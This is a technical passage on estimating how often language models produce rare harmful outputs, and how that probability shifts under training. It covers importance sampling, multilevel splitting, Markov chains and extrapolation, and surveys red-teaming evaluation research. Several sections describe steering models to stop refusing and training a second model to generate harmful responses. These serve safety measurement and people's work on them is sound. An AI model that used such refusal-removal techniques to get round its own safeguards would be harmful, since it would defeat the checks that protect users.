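In the threshold example, the score-function estimator needs about a million samples for a relative error of 10% because only about 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution in which harmful responses are common, and weights each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal. The same samples can estimate both p and its derivative, and a proposal that works well for p often works well for the derivative too.

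### Reweighting the samples

Let q(y) be the probability of response y under the proposal, and let its weight be w(y) = π_θ(y)/q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for p by q(y) gives

p = Σ_y q(y) · w(y) · 1_A(y) = E_q[w · 1_A],

where E_q is an average over responses drawn from the proposal. The same step turns the score-function formula into

D_v p = E_q[w · 1_A · S].

S is still the score of the model under test, not of the proposal. Both estimators are unbiased if the proposal gives positive probability to every harmful response that the model can produce. As before, only the harmful responses need calculation beyond the judge's verdict.

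The mean square of a one-sample estimate of p is E_q[w² · 1_A]. One factor of w converts the average back to an average under the model, which leaves E[w · 1_A]. With m for the average score of the model's harmful responses, as before, the relative variances per sample are

- for p: E[w | A]/p − 1
- for D_v p: E[w · S² | A]/(p · m²) − 1

If the proposal is the model itself, every weight is 1 and these become the earlier formulas for crude Monte Carlo and the score-function estimator.

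### The ideal proposals

The relative variance for p is zero if every harmful response has weight p. The proposal that achieves this is

q(y) = π_θ(y) · 1_A(y) / p,

which is the model's own distribution restricted to harmful responses. For the derivative, the ideal proposal also weights each harmful response by the size of its score:

q(y) ∝ π_θ(y) · 1_A(y) · |S(y)|.

Both follow from the general rule that the variance is smallest when the proposal is proportional to the original probability times the absolute value of the quantity being averaged. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) proves this rule. With such a proposal, every sample contributes a term of the same magnitude, but for the derivative the signs can differ, so the variance is zero only if all harmful responses have scores of the same sign.

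Suppose half of the harmful responses, by probability, have a score of 0.5 and the other half have a score of 5. The ideal proposal for p draws both kinds equally often, while the ideal proposal for the derivative draws the second kind ten times as often as the first. Using the proposal for p to estimate the derivative gives a relative variance of 0.67, and using the proposal for the derivative to estimate p gives 2.0. Both are far below 9,999. The mismatch is serious only when some harmful responses have scores near zero, because the derivative's proposal almost never draws them and most runs then underestimate p.

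A full gradient has one component per parameter, and no single proposal is ideal for all of them. Replacing |S| with the length of the score vector minimises the sum of the components' variances. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) argues that direction matters as well as length, and favours actions whose contribution points along the expected gradient.

Neither ideal proposal is available in practice, because its normalising constant is p or a closely related average. Both serve as targets for approximation.

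### The threshold example with a shifted proposal

Let the proposal be a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the threshold c = 3.719 instead of 0. Half of its draws are then harmful. The weight is

w(x) = φ(x)/φ(x − c) = exp(−cx + c²/2),

which is about 0.001 at the threshold and falls by a factor of 41 for each unit above it. The mean square of the estimate of p is e^(c²) · [1 − Φ(2c)], and for the derivative it is 1 + c² times as large. Dividing by the squared means and subtracting 1 gives relative variances of 4.2 for p and 3.9 for the derivative. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 420 samples for p and 390 for the derivative, instead of a million.

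With importance sampling, the derivative is slightly easier to estimate than p in this example, which is never the case with crude sampling. The score rises with x while the weight falls, so their product varies a little less than the weight alone.

The position of the proposal matters a great deal:

| Mean of the proposal | Relative variance per sample, p | Relative variance per sample, derivative |
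|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude sampling) | 9,999 | 10,030 |
| 2 | 28 | 27 |
| 3.719 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 53 | 49 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 29,000 |

When the proposal has a mean of 8, nearly every draw is harmful, but the estimates are worse than with crude sampling. Most of p comes from values just above the threshold. This proposal rarely produces those values, and they have very large weights when it does. A high rate of harmful samples is therefore not evidence of a good proposal.

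The proposal also needs to be wide enough. A normal proposal with a standard deviation below about 0.71 has such a thin tail that the estimator's variance is infinite, even though harmful values of X have a standard deviation of only 0.23. Owen (2018) notes more generally in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A common safeguard is defensive importance sampling, which takes a fixed share of the samples from the original model. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and the mean square is at most ten times that of crude sampling.

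For the derivative of log p, it is better to divide the estimate of p's derivative by the estimate of p. This ratio, Σ w · 1_A · S over Σ w · 1_A, is a weighted average of the scores of the harmful samples, in which errors in the number and weight of those samples largely cancel. It has a small bias that shrinks with more samples. In the threshold example, 100 samples from the centred proposal give the derivative of log p to within about 1%.

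The centred proposal does not quite have bounded relative error. If we raise the threshold to 4.753, where p is one in a million, and move the proposal with it, the relative variances rise to 5.4 for p and 5.2 for the derivative. For large c they grow in proportion to c, while the crude relative variance grows faster than e^(c²/2). The proposal does have a weaker property, asymptotic optimality, which means that the estimator's mean square and squared mean go to zero at the same exponential rate. Tuffin and Ridder (2012) describe this property in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*.

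### Nakayama's theorems on highly reliable systems

The oldest detailed results on rare-event derivatives come from reliability engineering. Nakayama studied systems built from several types of component, which fail at random and are then repaired. The rare event is that the whole system fails before it returns to the state where every component works. Repair rates are fixed, and the failure rate of component type i is a constant times ε^(b_i), with each b_i at least 1. As ε goes to zero, the probability of the rare event shrinks like ε^r for some r. Nakayama used the score-function estimator for the derivatives of this probability with respect to the failure rates.

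Under crude simulation, the relative error of every derivative grows without limit as ε shrinks, but for some derivatives it grows no faster than the relative error of the probability itself. Nakayama proves that this holds for a component type if it has one of the highest failure rates, or if its failure can trigger a step on one of the most likely paths to system failure. These are exactly the component types with the largest sensitivities (failure rate times derivative), so crude simulation does relatively well on the parameters whose proportional changes affect the probability most.

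The proof uses a limit theorem. When ε is small enough, a system that fails has almost certainly followed one of a small, finite set of most likely paths. The derivative for a component that matters only on other paths depends on much rarer events.

An example in the paper shows how large the gap can be. Types 1 and 2 have two components each, with failure rate ε, and type 3 has a single component with failure rate ε³. The system fails when all components of any one type are down. Its failure probability is about ε, and nearly all failures occur because both components of type 1 or both of type 2 have failed. When ε = 0.0001, type 3 causes only about one system failure in 40,000, but the derivative with respect to type 3's failure rate comes almost entirely from those failures. Crude simulation then needs 40 billion samples to estimate this derivative with a relative error of 10%.

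Balanced failure biasing, a form of importance sampling due to Shahabuddin, changes the transition probabilities as follows:

1. When every component works, each possible failure becomes equally likely.
2. When both failures and repairs are possible, the total probability of a failure rises to a fixed value, usually between 0.5 and 0.9, and the possible failures share it equally.
3. The repairs share the remaining probability in their original proportions.

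Every transition now has a probability that does not vanish with ε, so the probability of every path to failure does not vanish either. A path with original probability of order ε^k has a weight of the same order, so it adds a term of order ε^(2k) to the mean square of the estimate of p. Its squared contribution to the mean is also of order ε^(2k), so the relative error stays bounded. Nakayama extends this result to the derivative of the probability with respect to each component's failure rate.

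The table gives the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error in the example, with ε = 0.0001 and a failure probability of 0.5 in step 2.

| Quantity | Crude simulation | Balanced failure biasing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of system failure | 1 million | 800 |
| Derivative, failure rate of type 1 | 5 million | 4,400 |
| Derivative, failure rate of type 3 | 40 billion | 200 |

(The paper's formula for the probability gives 1,700 instead of 800, but the path probabilities in the example and the paper's figures for the derivatives imply 800.) The entries in the right-hand column stay almost the same however small ε becomes.

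Nakayama also simulated a larger computing system, with processors, disk controllers and six clusters of disks, and estimated its mean time to failure. Each method used one million simulated failures and repairs. For the sensitivity to the failure rate of one unusually reliable disk cluster, crude simulation gave an estimate 2.6 times too large, with a 99% confidence interval of ±570%. Balanced failure biasing came within 2% of the true value, with an interval of ±35%. It narrowed the interval for the mean time to failure by less, from ±26% to ±6%. As the theory predicts, precision improved most for the derivative with respect to a rare cause.

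A derivative can be hard to estimate even when the quantity itself is easy to estimate. *On derivative estimation of the mean time to failure in simulations* (1998) shows this for an average that crude simulation estimates with bounded relative error. For some of the average's derivatives, the relative error is unbounded under crude simulation but bounded under balanced failure biasing.

### One sampler for the probability and its gradient

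Bai, He and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Gradient Estimation*, generalise the idea that a good sampler for estimating a probability is also good for estimating its gradient. They consider expectations of the form E[f(X) · 1(g(X) ≥ γ)], where the event g(X) ≥ γ becomes rarer as the threshold γ rises. When f is the score, this expectation is the derivative of the event's probability.

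Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- X has a multivariate normal distribution.
- g is piecewise linear, so the event is a union of regions with flat sides.
- f is piecewise polynomial. The score for the mean of a normal distribution is linear in X, so it qualifies.

The sampler finds the most likely point in each region, centres a normal distribution with the original covariance on each point, and draws from the equally weighted mixture. In one dimension with a single threshold, this is the centred proposal from the threshold example. Earlier work had shown that the sampler is efficient for estimating the probability of the event. The new theorem states that the mean square of the weighted estimate of E[f · 1], divided by the squared probability of the event, does not grow exponentially as γ rises.

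The main step of the proof compares a region's contribution to the mean square with its squared probability. If x* is the most likely point of the region and the distribution is centred on zero, the region's probability is e^(−x*ᵀΣ⁻¹x*/2) times a factor that changes at most polynomially in γ. Its contribution to the mean square is at most e^(−x*ᵀΣ⁻¹x*) times a polynomial. Dividing by the squared probability cancels the exponentials. The polynomial f affects only the remaining factor, so the same sampler works for the probability and for the gradient. This factor can still grow polynomially, so the result is weaker than bounded relative error.

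One of their experiments uses the score function to estimate the gradient of an objective with respect to the mean of X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables. The event occurs when 2X₁ + X₂ or X₁ + 2X₂ reaches γ, and the objective is the average of X₁² + X₂² + 0.01 over the event. As γ goes from 4 to 11, the probability of the event falls from about 6% to roughly one in a million. The efficiency ratio is the variance per sample divided by the squared objective.

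| γ | Objective, crude | Objective, importance sampling | Gradient, crude | Gradient, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 | 82 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 754 | 2.9 | 4,980 | 19 |
| 11 | 1.3 million | 6.3 | 19 million | 79 |

The choice of denominator accounts for much of why the gradient looks several times harder to estimate than the objective. At γ = 7, the gradient is 2.2 times as large as the objective. Dividing by the squared gradient instead of the squared objective gives a ratio of about 3.7, close to the objective's 2.9.

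Another experiment uses the pathwise estimator, which is valid there because θ multiplies part of the objective and does not move the event. The gains were similar. Bai and colleagues also priced an option on two assets, although the theorem does not cover its exponential payoff. As the strike price rose from 58 to 68, the efficiency ratio for the derivative with respect to an asset's price rose from 5 to about 80 million under crude simulation, and from 0.5 to about 14 under importance sampling.

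### Gradients that nearly cancel

Bai and colleagues measure precision relative to the event's probability because positive and negative contributions to the gradient can cancel and leave it close to zero, so no bound relative to the gradient's size could hold in general. Nakayama bounds the error relative to the derivative, but uses one of the proof's technical assumptions to rule out cancellation.

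In the earlier example, the training step mostly changes formality of tone. Harmful responses have an average score of m = 0.1 along that direction, with a standard deviation of about 1. With the centred proposal, 420 samples are enough to estimate p to within 10%, but the standard error for the derivative of log p is 0.11, so the sign of the effect remains unknown. Estimating the derivative to within 10% takes about 52,000 samples, far fewer than the 100 million needed with crude sampling but over a hundred times as many as p requires.

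If the harmful responses divide evenly between scores of 4 and −4, the derivative is zero and 420 samples give a standard error of about 0.45. The ideal proposal for the derivative does not help, because the scores differ only in sign. One remedy is to estimate the positive and negative contributions separately, each with its own proposal, which gives zero variance for both if the proposals are ideal. With imperfect proposals, however, both estimates have errors, and these can exceed a small difference between two large contributions.

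### Learned proposals

In the threshold example we know where to put the proposal. For a complicated system, a program has to learn it from samples. For example, the cross-entropy method draws a preliminary sample and uses it to pick the member of a family of distributions that is closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024) apply this method to reinforcement learning. They alternate between fitting the sampling policy that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate and updating the trained policy, with defensive importance sampling as a safeguard.

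A learned proposal depends on the random samples used to fit it, so its accuracy varies between runs. Tuffin and Ridder illustrate this with an exponential variable of rate 1 and the event that it falls below 0.01, which has probability 0.00995. They used 1,000 preliminary samples, about ten of which fell below 0.01, to choose the rate of an exponential proposal, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The relative variance per sample of the resulting estimators ranged from about 0.5 to 4.6, solely because the preliminary samples differed. Even the highest value was far below that of crude sampling, which is about 100.

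They therefore propose a probabilistic version of bounded relative error, in which the relative error stays below a constant with any chosen probability below 1. Their definition doesn't count the effort spent on learning, and they note that a truly robust method would also keep this preliminary effort bounded. That requirement is harder to meet for rare harm because, at p = 0.0001, 1,000 preliminary samples from the model would usually contain no harmful responses, so there would be nothing to fit.

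### RePULSe

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned proposal to safety training. Ordinary reinforcement learning seldom samples rare bad responses, so it seldom lowers their probability directly. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce bad responses and then trains the main model to make them less likely.

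For each prompt, RePULSe minimises a loss whose gradient has two parts:

∇L_r + α · E_σ[∇ log π_θ(y | x)].

L_r is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which raises the average reward. The other part lowers the log-probability of responses drawn from a target distribution σ, and α sets its strength. Zhao and colleagues consider two targets, where r(y) is the score from a reward model:

- σ(y) ∝ π_θ(y) for responses with r(y) below a cut-off, and 0 for all others
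- σ(y) ∝ π_θ(y) · e^(−βr(y)), which favours low rewards without a sharp cut-off

If "harmful" means a reward below the cut-off, the cut-off target is the ideal proposal for estimating p. The average score under it is E[S | A], so the added part of the gradient is α times the gradient of log p. RePULSe with this target therefore trains directly on log p. The exponential target replaces log p with a smooth substitute, log E[e^(−βr)].

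Nobody can sample from σ exactly, so RePULSe draws several responses from the second model, q, and weights each one in proportion to σ(y)/q(y). It divides the weights by their sum because the normalising constant of σ is unknown, which makes the estimate biased. The two larger experiments described below used only four or five responses per prompt. If all of those are good, their weights still sum to 1, and the update lowers the probability of good responses. RePULSe trains q alongside the main model, with a loss that penalises q for missing any part of σ, so that q covers many kinds of bad response.

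The exponential target worked better than the cut-off in preliminary tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the cut-off gives no signal when no sampled response falls below it. All the main experiments use the exponential target.

In one experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the total probability of bad outputs could be calculated exactly. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while RePULSe kept lowering it to a much smaller final value. The two methods had nearly identical average rewards.

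The larger experiments used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Responses had at most 20 tokens for the smaller model and 100 for the larger. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model, where rewards ran from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger, where they ran from about −10 to 10. RePULSe takes two sets of samples per step, so the other methods received twice as many updates to keep the number of samples equal. RePULSe still had lower rates of bad outputs for a given average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The advantage appeared mainly where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe also beat a version of itself that used the main model as the proposal, which is the most direct evidence that the learned proposal helped.

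For the smaller model, the evaluation counted bad outputs among five responses to each of 10,000 new prompts, repeated over ten training runs. Zhao and colleagues also report the average return of the worst 0.01% of these samples, a share they chose to match the rewards of the bad outputs. If bad outputs occurred at about that rate, each run produced around five and all ten runs about 50, which gives a relative error of roughly 14%. For the larger model, the corresponding share was 0.3%.

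RePULSe also appeared to resist an automated attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, but that test covered only ten prompts. Zhao and colleagues caution that the results depend on training close to convergence. With weaker penalties for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge, and the baselines with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. They also expect a model that starts out safer to give the second model less signal to learn from. The second model is itself harmful and could do damage if someone stole or released it.

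These experiments measure the benefit for training, not the accuracy of a gradient estimate. In principle, the same second model could serve as a proposal for measuring p, though using steered models this way has its own methods and difficulties.

### Where the theory fails for language models

The theorem of Bai and colleagues relies on finding the most likely point of every region that makes up the event. Harmful responses to one request can be of many kinds, and nobody has a list of them. A proposal that misses one kind can give a wrong estimate with a small standard error. Suppose the harmful event in the threshold example also includes X < −3.719. Then p doubles to 0.0002, and its derivative at θ = 0 is zero, because moving θ makes one tail more likely and the other equally less likely. Samples from the proposal centred on 3.719 practically never reach the lower tail, so the estimates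 would be about 0.0001 for p and 0.000396 for the derivative, both with small standard errors. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of lower-tail samples that occur about once in 20 trillion draws and have weights of around a billion.

Balanced failure biasing requires less knowledge of the event, but it still requires knowing which steps are failures and which are repairs. A language model's tokens have no such labels, and making every token equally likely would produce gibberish rather than harmful text.

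Long responses also increase the variance of the weights, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token and small differences between the model and the proposal multiply. If each token independently raises the mean squared weight by 1%, then 1,000 tokens raise it by a factor of about 21,000, which exceeds the relative variance of crude sampling at p = 0.0001 (about 10,000). A useful proposal for long text must therefore stay very close to the model except at the few tokens that decide between refusal and compliance.

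Even a proposal that does this leaves the noise in the scores. Suppose we add the 1,000 routine tokens from before to the threshold example and shift only X. The weights are unchanged, so the estimate of p still has a relative variance of 4.2. The estimate of the derivative has a relative variance of about 335, because each routine token adds its own score. That is about 2,000 times lower than with crude sampling, but the derivative still needs 80 times as many samples as p. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes how the error grows as the event becomes rarer, for a fixed number of variables. The theorem does not limit how the error grows with the length of the response.

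## Estimating rare-output probabilities in language models

Since a language model has no known region of harm and no labelled failures, researchers have looked for its rare outputs in other ways. Most of their methods estimate p itself, but they are still useful for studying fine-tuning. Estimates of p before and after training give the log-ratio shift, and an error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels. Some of the methods also give the derivative with little extra computation.

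### Searching for rare prompts

To test methods for estimating how often a rare token becomes a model's top prediction, Wu and Hilton built eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution, they ran 2^32 prompts (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, then picked up to 256 rare target tokens. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls, so crude Monte Carlo would almost never sample a prompt that produced a target token.

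Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts. The simpler one changes the probability of each prompt token separately:

1. Draw a batch of 256 prompts and use backpropagation to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit.
2. Multiply the original probability of each token by e^(s/T), where s is this estimated effect and T is a temperature, and rescale.
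3. Draw the next batch from the new distribution and compute a weighted estimate of p.
4. Repeat for 256 batches and average the estimates.

This procedure ignores interactions between tokens, so it does badly if, for example, the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match. The other method draws whole prompts with probability proportional to their original probability times e^(M/T), where M is the target's logit. It can't sample from that distribution directly, so it takes a random walk. It changes one token at a time, using the gradient as a guide, and accepts or rejects each change so that the walk visits prompts in those proportions.

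Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the final activations for 65,536 ordinary prompts, without any search, and splits each activation into a part along one direction that matters for the target token and a remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the method treats them as independent. It can therefore combine any first part with any remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. Its estimate is the share of these in which the target token has the highest logit.

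Pairing helps most when both parts matter equally. Suppose Z in the threshold example is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. Pairing n draws of one with n draws of the other reaches a relative error of 10% when n is about 46,000, while crude sampling needs a million draws. If only one part mattered, pairing would not help.

The table shows each method's average loss on the scale described earlier, which penalises underestimates more heavily.

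| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best result on the largest model had a loss of 1.48, which corresponds to an estimate 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. The random walk began to outperform the simpler search as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. More samples improved the decomposition only up to a point, since the two parts are not really independent.

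Searching fails if no one can find a prompt that triggers the event. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s summary of its own work, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the hash's probability. ARC therefore prefers methods that extrapolate from activations, even though they scored worse here.

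None of these methods gives a derivative directly, because under greedy decoding a small change in θ leaves almost every verdict unchanged. The boundary formula still applies, and importance sampling should make it easier to use because its proposals produce many more near ties between the target and its closest rival. An evaluator could average the sensitivity of the logit gap over those near ties, using the same importance weights, but the estimate would have the smoothing bias described earlier.

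### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu estimate the same probabilities by approaching the event in stages. Their method, a form of multilevel splitting, works on the final-layer activations:

1. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts and draw a population from it.
2. Score each activation by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Choose a level that part of the population exceeds, discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
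4. Move the copies in small random steps that follow the fitted distribution but stay above the level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares together.

In the threshold example, four stages that each keep a tenth of the population reach p = 0.0001. With N independent samples per stage, the relative variance is about 36/N, so a relative error of 10% takes 3,600 samples per stage, or 14,400 in total. Reaching p = 0.000001 with the same relative error takes six stages and 32,400 samples in total. These sample counts are best cases, because copies of the same survivor remain correlated until they have moved far enough apart.

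Parulekar and Liu also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which their search methods often return. They got around this by passing each method's estimates through a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but an evaluator in practice does not know those. The replacement, for a true probability p and an estimate q, is

loss = ∫ from p to q of (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

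with a further factor that puts rare and less rare events on the same scale. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. The exponent α sets the cost of underestimates. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and α = 1.5 penalises an estimate ten times too low exactly as much as one ten times too high.

The ranking of the methods depends on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate and so rarely incurs the heavy penalty for underestimates. The search methods, which had performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

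The decomposition overestimates more as events get rarer, so its bias doesn't cancel when measuring a shift. If training lowered a probability from one in a million to one in 100 million, the estimated drop would be too small. Splitting has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu trace some of splitting's worst underestimates to a poor fit between the assumed distribution and the real tails of the activations.

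The true values for the rarest events are uncertain too, because an event with probability one in a billion appears only about four times in 2^32 prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers and from single-token events. The method also gives no derivative by itself.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

For sampled responses to a fixed prompt, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a modified version of the model under test as the proposal. They adjust the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. To bring the proposal closer to the original model, they can mix the two models' probabilities at each token and can let the original model finish the response after a set number of tokens.

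Once the original model takes over after the opening tokens, each later token's probability ratio is 1. The weight therefore depends only on the opening tokens and doesn't become more variable as the output gets longer.

Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the adjustment, the mixing share and the handover point. They draw responses with random settings on 10% of the queries, weight the harmful ones to correct for not sampling from the original model, and pick the settings under which those responses have the highest weighted log-probability. They then use the same settings for every query. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful responses but also moves the proposal further from the original model. On all five models, the selected settings gave the smallest squared error among those compared.

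On StrongREJECT, most importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per query agreed with crude estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy and hallucination on two models, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as crude sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. Overall, they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

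If that saving applies at p = 0.0001, the relative variance per sample is between 500 and 1,000. This is much lower than 9,999, but well above the 4.2 of the centred proposal in the threshold example. Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of this order. At those variances, 500 samples give a relative error of 100% to 140%, so they can establish little more than the order of magnitude.

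The comparison is also weakest where events are rarest, because it leaves out queries for which the crude estimate was zero. A query with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of being left out. For the remaining queries at that probability, the crude estimates average 1.6 times the true probability.

This method gives a derivative of log p through the weighted average of scores described earlier, but the handover does not remove the score noise from later tokens. Both calculations require access to the model's weights.

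### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

Angell and colleagues require a proposal that can produce every response the original model can, which keeps the estimate unbiased. But as in the threshold example with two tails, an unbiased estimate can still be too low in nearly every run.

Suppose a model's harmful responses to some request are of two kinds. It gives plain instructions with probability 0.00002 and puts the same instructions in a story with probability 0.00008, so p is 0.0001. The proposal often gives plain instructions but writes the story only once in a million responses. Each story then has a weight of about 80. In a run of 1,000 samples, there are two possible outcomes:

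| Outcome | Chance | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| No story appears | 99.9% | about 0.00002 |
| One story appears | 0.1% | about 0.08 |

Averaged over many runs, the estimate is 0.0001, the correct value. But 999 runs in 1,000 give an estimate five times too low, and the remaining run gives one 800 times too high. In the runs that come out too low, the standard error does not reflect the stories missing from the sample.

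The effect on a measured shift can be worse, because the shift can have the wrong sign. If fine-tuning halves the probability of plain instructions and doubles that of stories, p rises from 0.0001 to 0.00017, a log-ratio shift of 0.53. An evaluator who sees only the plain instructions would report a shift of −0.69, meaning that the probability of harmful output had halved.

Common safeguards do little here. The weights of all responses should average 1, but missing the stories changes that average by only 0.00008. The cross-entropy method cannot detect the missing stories either, because it evaluates proposals using harmful responses drawn from the same family of proposals. With defensive importance sampling at a 10% share, a story would appear only once in about 112,000 draws. Mixing token by token gives a weaker guarantee than mixing whole responses. With equal shares, each token's ratio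 is at most 2, but the product over 20 tokens can reach about a million.

Very small estimates therefore need caution. Angell and colleagues estimate a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. This means the original model would almost never write the harmful answers that the proposal wrote, but it may still write others that the proposal seldom produces.

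High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. Because the estimate is never negative and its expected value is the true probability p, it has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding 10p. If two very different proposals give estimates that differ by a large factor, the higher one is usually closer to the truth, and the harmful responses that contributed to it may show which kind of response the other proposal missed.

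### A Markov chain over whole responses

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It starts with a numerical property φ of a response and samples from tilted distributions, in which the probability of response y is proportional to

π_θ(y) · e^(−λφ(y)).

A negative λ favours high values of φ, and λ = 0 gives the original model. To sample from a tilted distribution, the method repeatedly cuts the current response at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. It increases the magnitude of λ in ten steps, so each stage starts near its target distribution. MBAR, a technique from chemical physics, then combines the samples from all the stages. It solves for the normalising constants that make the overlapping distributions consistent, and reweights every sample back to λ = 0.

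Dorman and colleagues tested this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fixed the prompt, generated completions of up to 100 tokens, and studied two properties: the log-probability of the completion and a readability index based on word and sentence length. Text that only an adult could read is a kind of failure for such a model. They used about 400 million tokens for each property and gave direct sampling the same number.

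In the tails, the chain gave much narrower relative confidence intervals and reached densities orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could measure. But doubling the number of steps changed a few tail estimates by almost their full value, so those estimates had not converged and only their order of magnitude is reliable. Dorman and colleagues conclude that longer chains would help more than additional ones, because additional chains reduce the variance but not the bias.

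The chain is not limited by which harmful outputs a less safe model tends to miss, but it needs a property φ that changes gradually. If φ is the harm indicator and p is 0.0001, tilting does not guide the chain until a new ending happens to be harmful, which takes thousands of tries. A graded severity score could guide it to harmful responses if the chain can reach them through milder ones. Dorman and colleagues also recommend a smooth substitute when the property of interest is almost always zero.

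Once the chain has found harmful responses, a weighted average of their scores estimates the derivative of log p, using the same weights that MBAR uses to estimate p. Consecutive responses share much of their text, so there are far fewer independent scores than samples.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

An evaluator can also blend the logits of a less safe model with those of the original, giving the original's logits weight α, so that α = 0 is the less safe model and α = 1 is the original. The evaluator measures how often the blended model complies at values of α where compliance is still fairly common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the original's compliance rate.

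On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than crude sampling for a ranking task. The task was to take harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and identify which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Ranking is easier than measuring p because an error that multiplied every estimate by ten would not change the order. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used as its proposal a version of the model that no longer refuses, without the refinements of Angell and colleagues.

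The line can be wrong even with perfect measurements. In the threshold example, let the less safe model be a normal distribution centred on 3.719. Blending the log densities moves the mean steadily from 3.719 to 0. Fitting the best line to the exact probabilities at α = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and extending it to α = 1 gives 0.0008, which is eight times too high because the true curve bends downwards. The relationship looked close to linear for Qwen, but this was observed in only one model and has no theory behind it.

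The method can also estimate the derivative of log p. The extrapolated log p is a fixed weighted sum of the measured values, so its derivative is the same weighted sum of their derivatives. These are easy to estimate because harmful outputs are common in the blends. In the threshold example, the estimate is 2.76, and the true value is 3.96.

A more serious objection is that the less safe model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose removing refusals makes harmful plain instructions common but leaves harmful stories rare. The fitted line then reflects only the plain instructions, so the extrapolation is too low if the original model's remaining harm is mostly stories. One suggested remedy is to cap how much more probable the blend can make any token than the original does, which limits how far the blend can drift towards the less safe model's most common failures. But the cap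 is mainly a way to design a proposal for importance sampling, and log p may not be linear along the capped path.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

All the methods for sampled responses so far deal with one query at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how high the probability of harm will be for the riskiest of n future queries, given a much smaller evaluation set. They convert each query's probability of harm to a score,

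ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, motivates the line, because the tails of many distributions become straight on such a plot.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a harm probability p of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001. On this line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies ln p by two-thirds. The forecast p is about 0.002 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000. Queries rarer than one in 1,000 would contribute most of the average p, so a test on 1,000 queries would miss much of the total risk.

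In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

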